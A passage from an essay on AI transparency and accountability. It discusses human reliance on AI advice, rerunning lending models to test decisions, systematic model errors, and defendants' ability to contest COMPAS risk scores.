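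Buijsman replies that a program's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the final decision, because a person usually makes it with the program's help. In one experiment, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with advice from an AI that was right 86% of the time. In the control group, they got 55.5% right on their own and 53.9% after seeing the advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. People can also trust a program too much. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an AI that was 85% accurate did worse than recruiters with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

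These results show that an accurate but opaque program may not improve decisions, but not that explaining the program would. In the pooled studies of explainable AI, explanations added little to the benefit of advice alone. Buijsman accepts that current explanations usually fall short, and suggests giving AI a different role, one that lets people explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system. For example, a bank might use a network to flag application forms that probably contain typing errors, while its officers apply a written rule. The applicant would get a complete explanation of the decision, even though nobody could explain why the network had flagged the form.

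### Rerunning a model and repeating its errors

Zerilli and colleagues allow that a stricter standard could be fair where machines have the potential to do much better than people. They deny that this applies to transparency, because they know of nobody who has argued that algorithms have more potential for it. But algorithms clearly do have more potential in one respect, because we can rerun them with different inputs. A lender can run the credit model on all eight kinds of applicant in a moment and find out exactly what difference a longer history would have made. We can't test a judge this way. If we ask how she would have ruled had the defendant been better groomed, we get another self-report, and if we show her the same case again with a different photograph, she may remember it.

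The difference is partly in how much effort testing takes. Researchers can estimate how people weigh factors by having each person make a hundred similar choices, but few courts could arrange this. Rerunning a model also has limits. The lender has to keep the exact version that made the decision, and a language model may answer the same question differently the second time. Reruns also show how the output depends on the input, but not how the model produced it. Even so, it seems reasonable to expect a lender to test its model in ways that nobody could test a judge. This need not be a double standard. If every decision-maker has to be as transparent as the stakes justify and reasonable effort allows, the same rule will require more reruns from a lender's model and more explanation of aims and values from a judge.

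Another difference is that a model repeats its errors. Suppose 10,000 people a year apply for a loan with a short history and no other problem, and the lender's policy is to approve them. If 100 officers each handle 100 of these applications, and each officer has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the policy and refusing them all, on average five officers will make this mistake and wrongly refuse 500 people in total. If a single model handles every application and has the same 5% chance of containing the error, the average is also 500, but any one version of the model will wrongly refuse either nobody or all 10,000. An applicant refused by a mistaken officer can try another branch, but that won't help if every branch uses the same faulty model.

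Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people's decisions have just as much reach. A supreme court's ruling binds everybody in the country, and a bigger impact raises the stakes, which calls for a stricter standard whoever decides. This is right, but it supports strict rules for widely used models, since few loan officers have that kind of reach. An error that recurs 10,000 times is also easier to find in the records than five officers' separate misunderstandings, and the lender can correct it everywhere at once. That is a reason to require lenders to keep records and check them for patterns, as well as to explain individual refusals.

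Transparency helps applicants and defendants only if they can use it. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, suggests that people should at least be able to contest a system's outputs when its inner workings cannot be made transparent. Judges in several American states can consult COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely someone is to reoffend. The company treats its calculations as a trade secret, and some courts have not let defendants challenge the program as they could a human witness. If defendants had a right to have the program rerun with a disputed fact corrected, they could find out whether that fact affected their score without the company having to publish its code.
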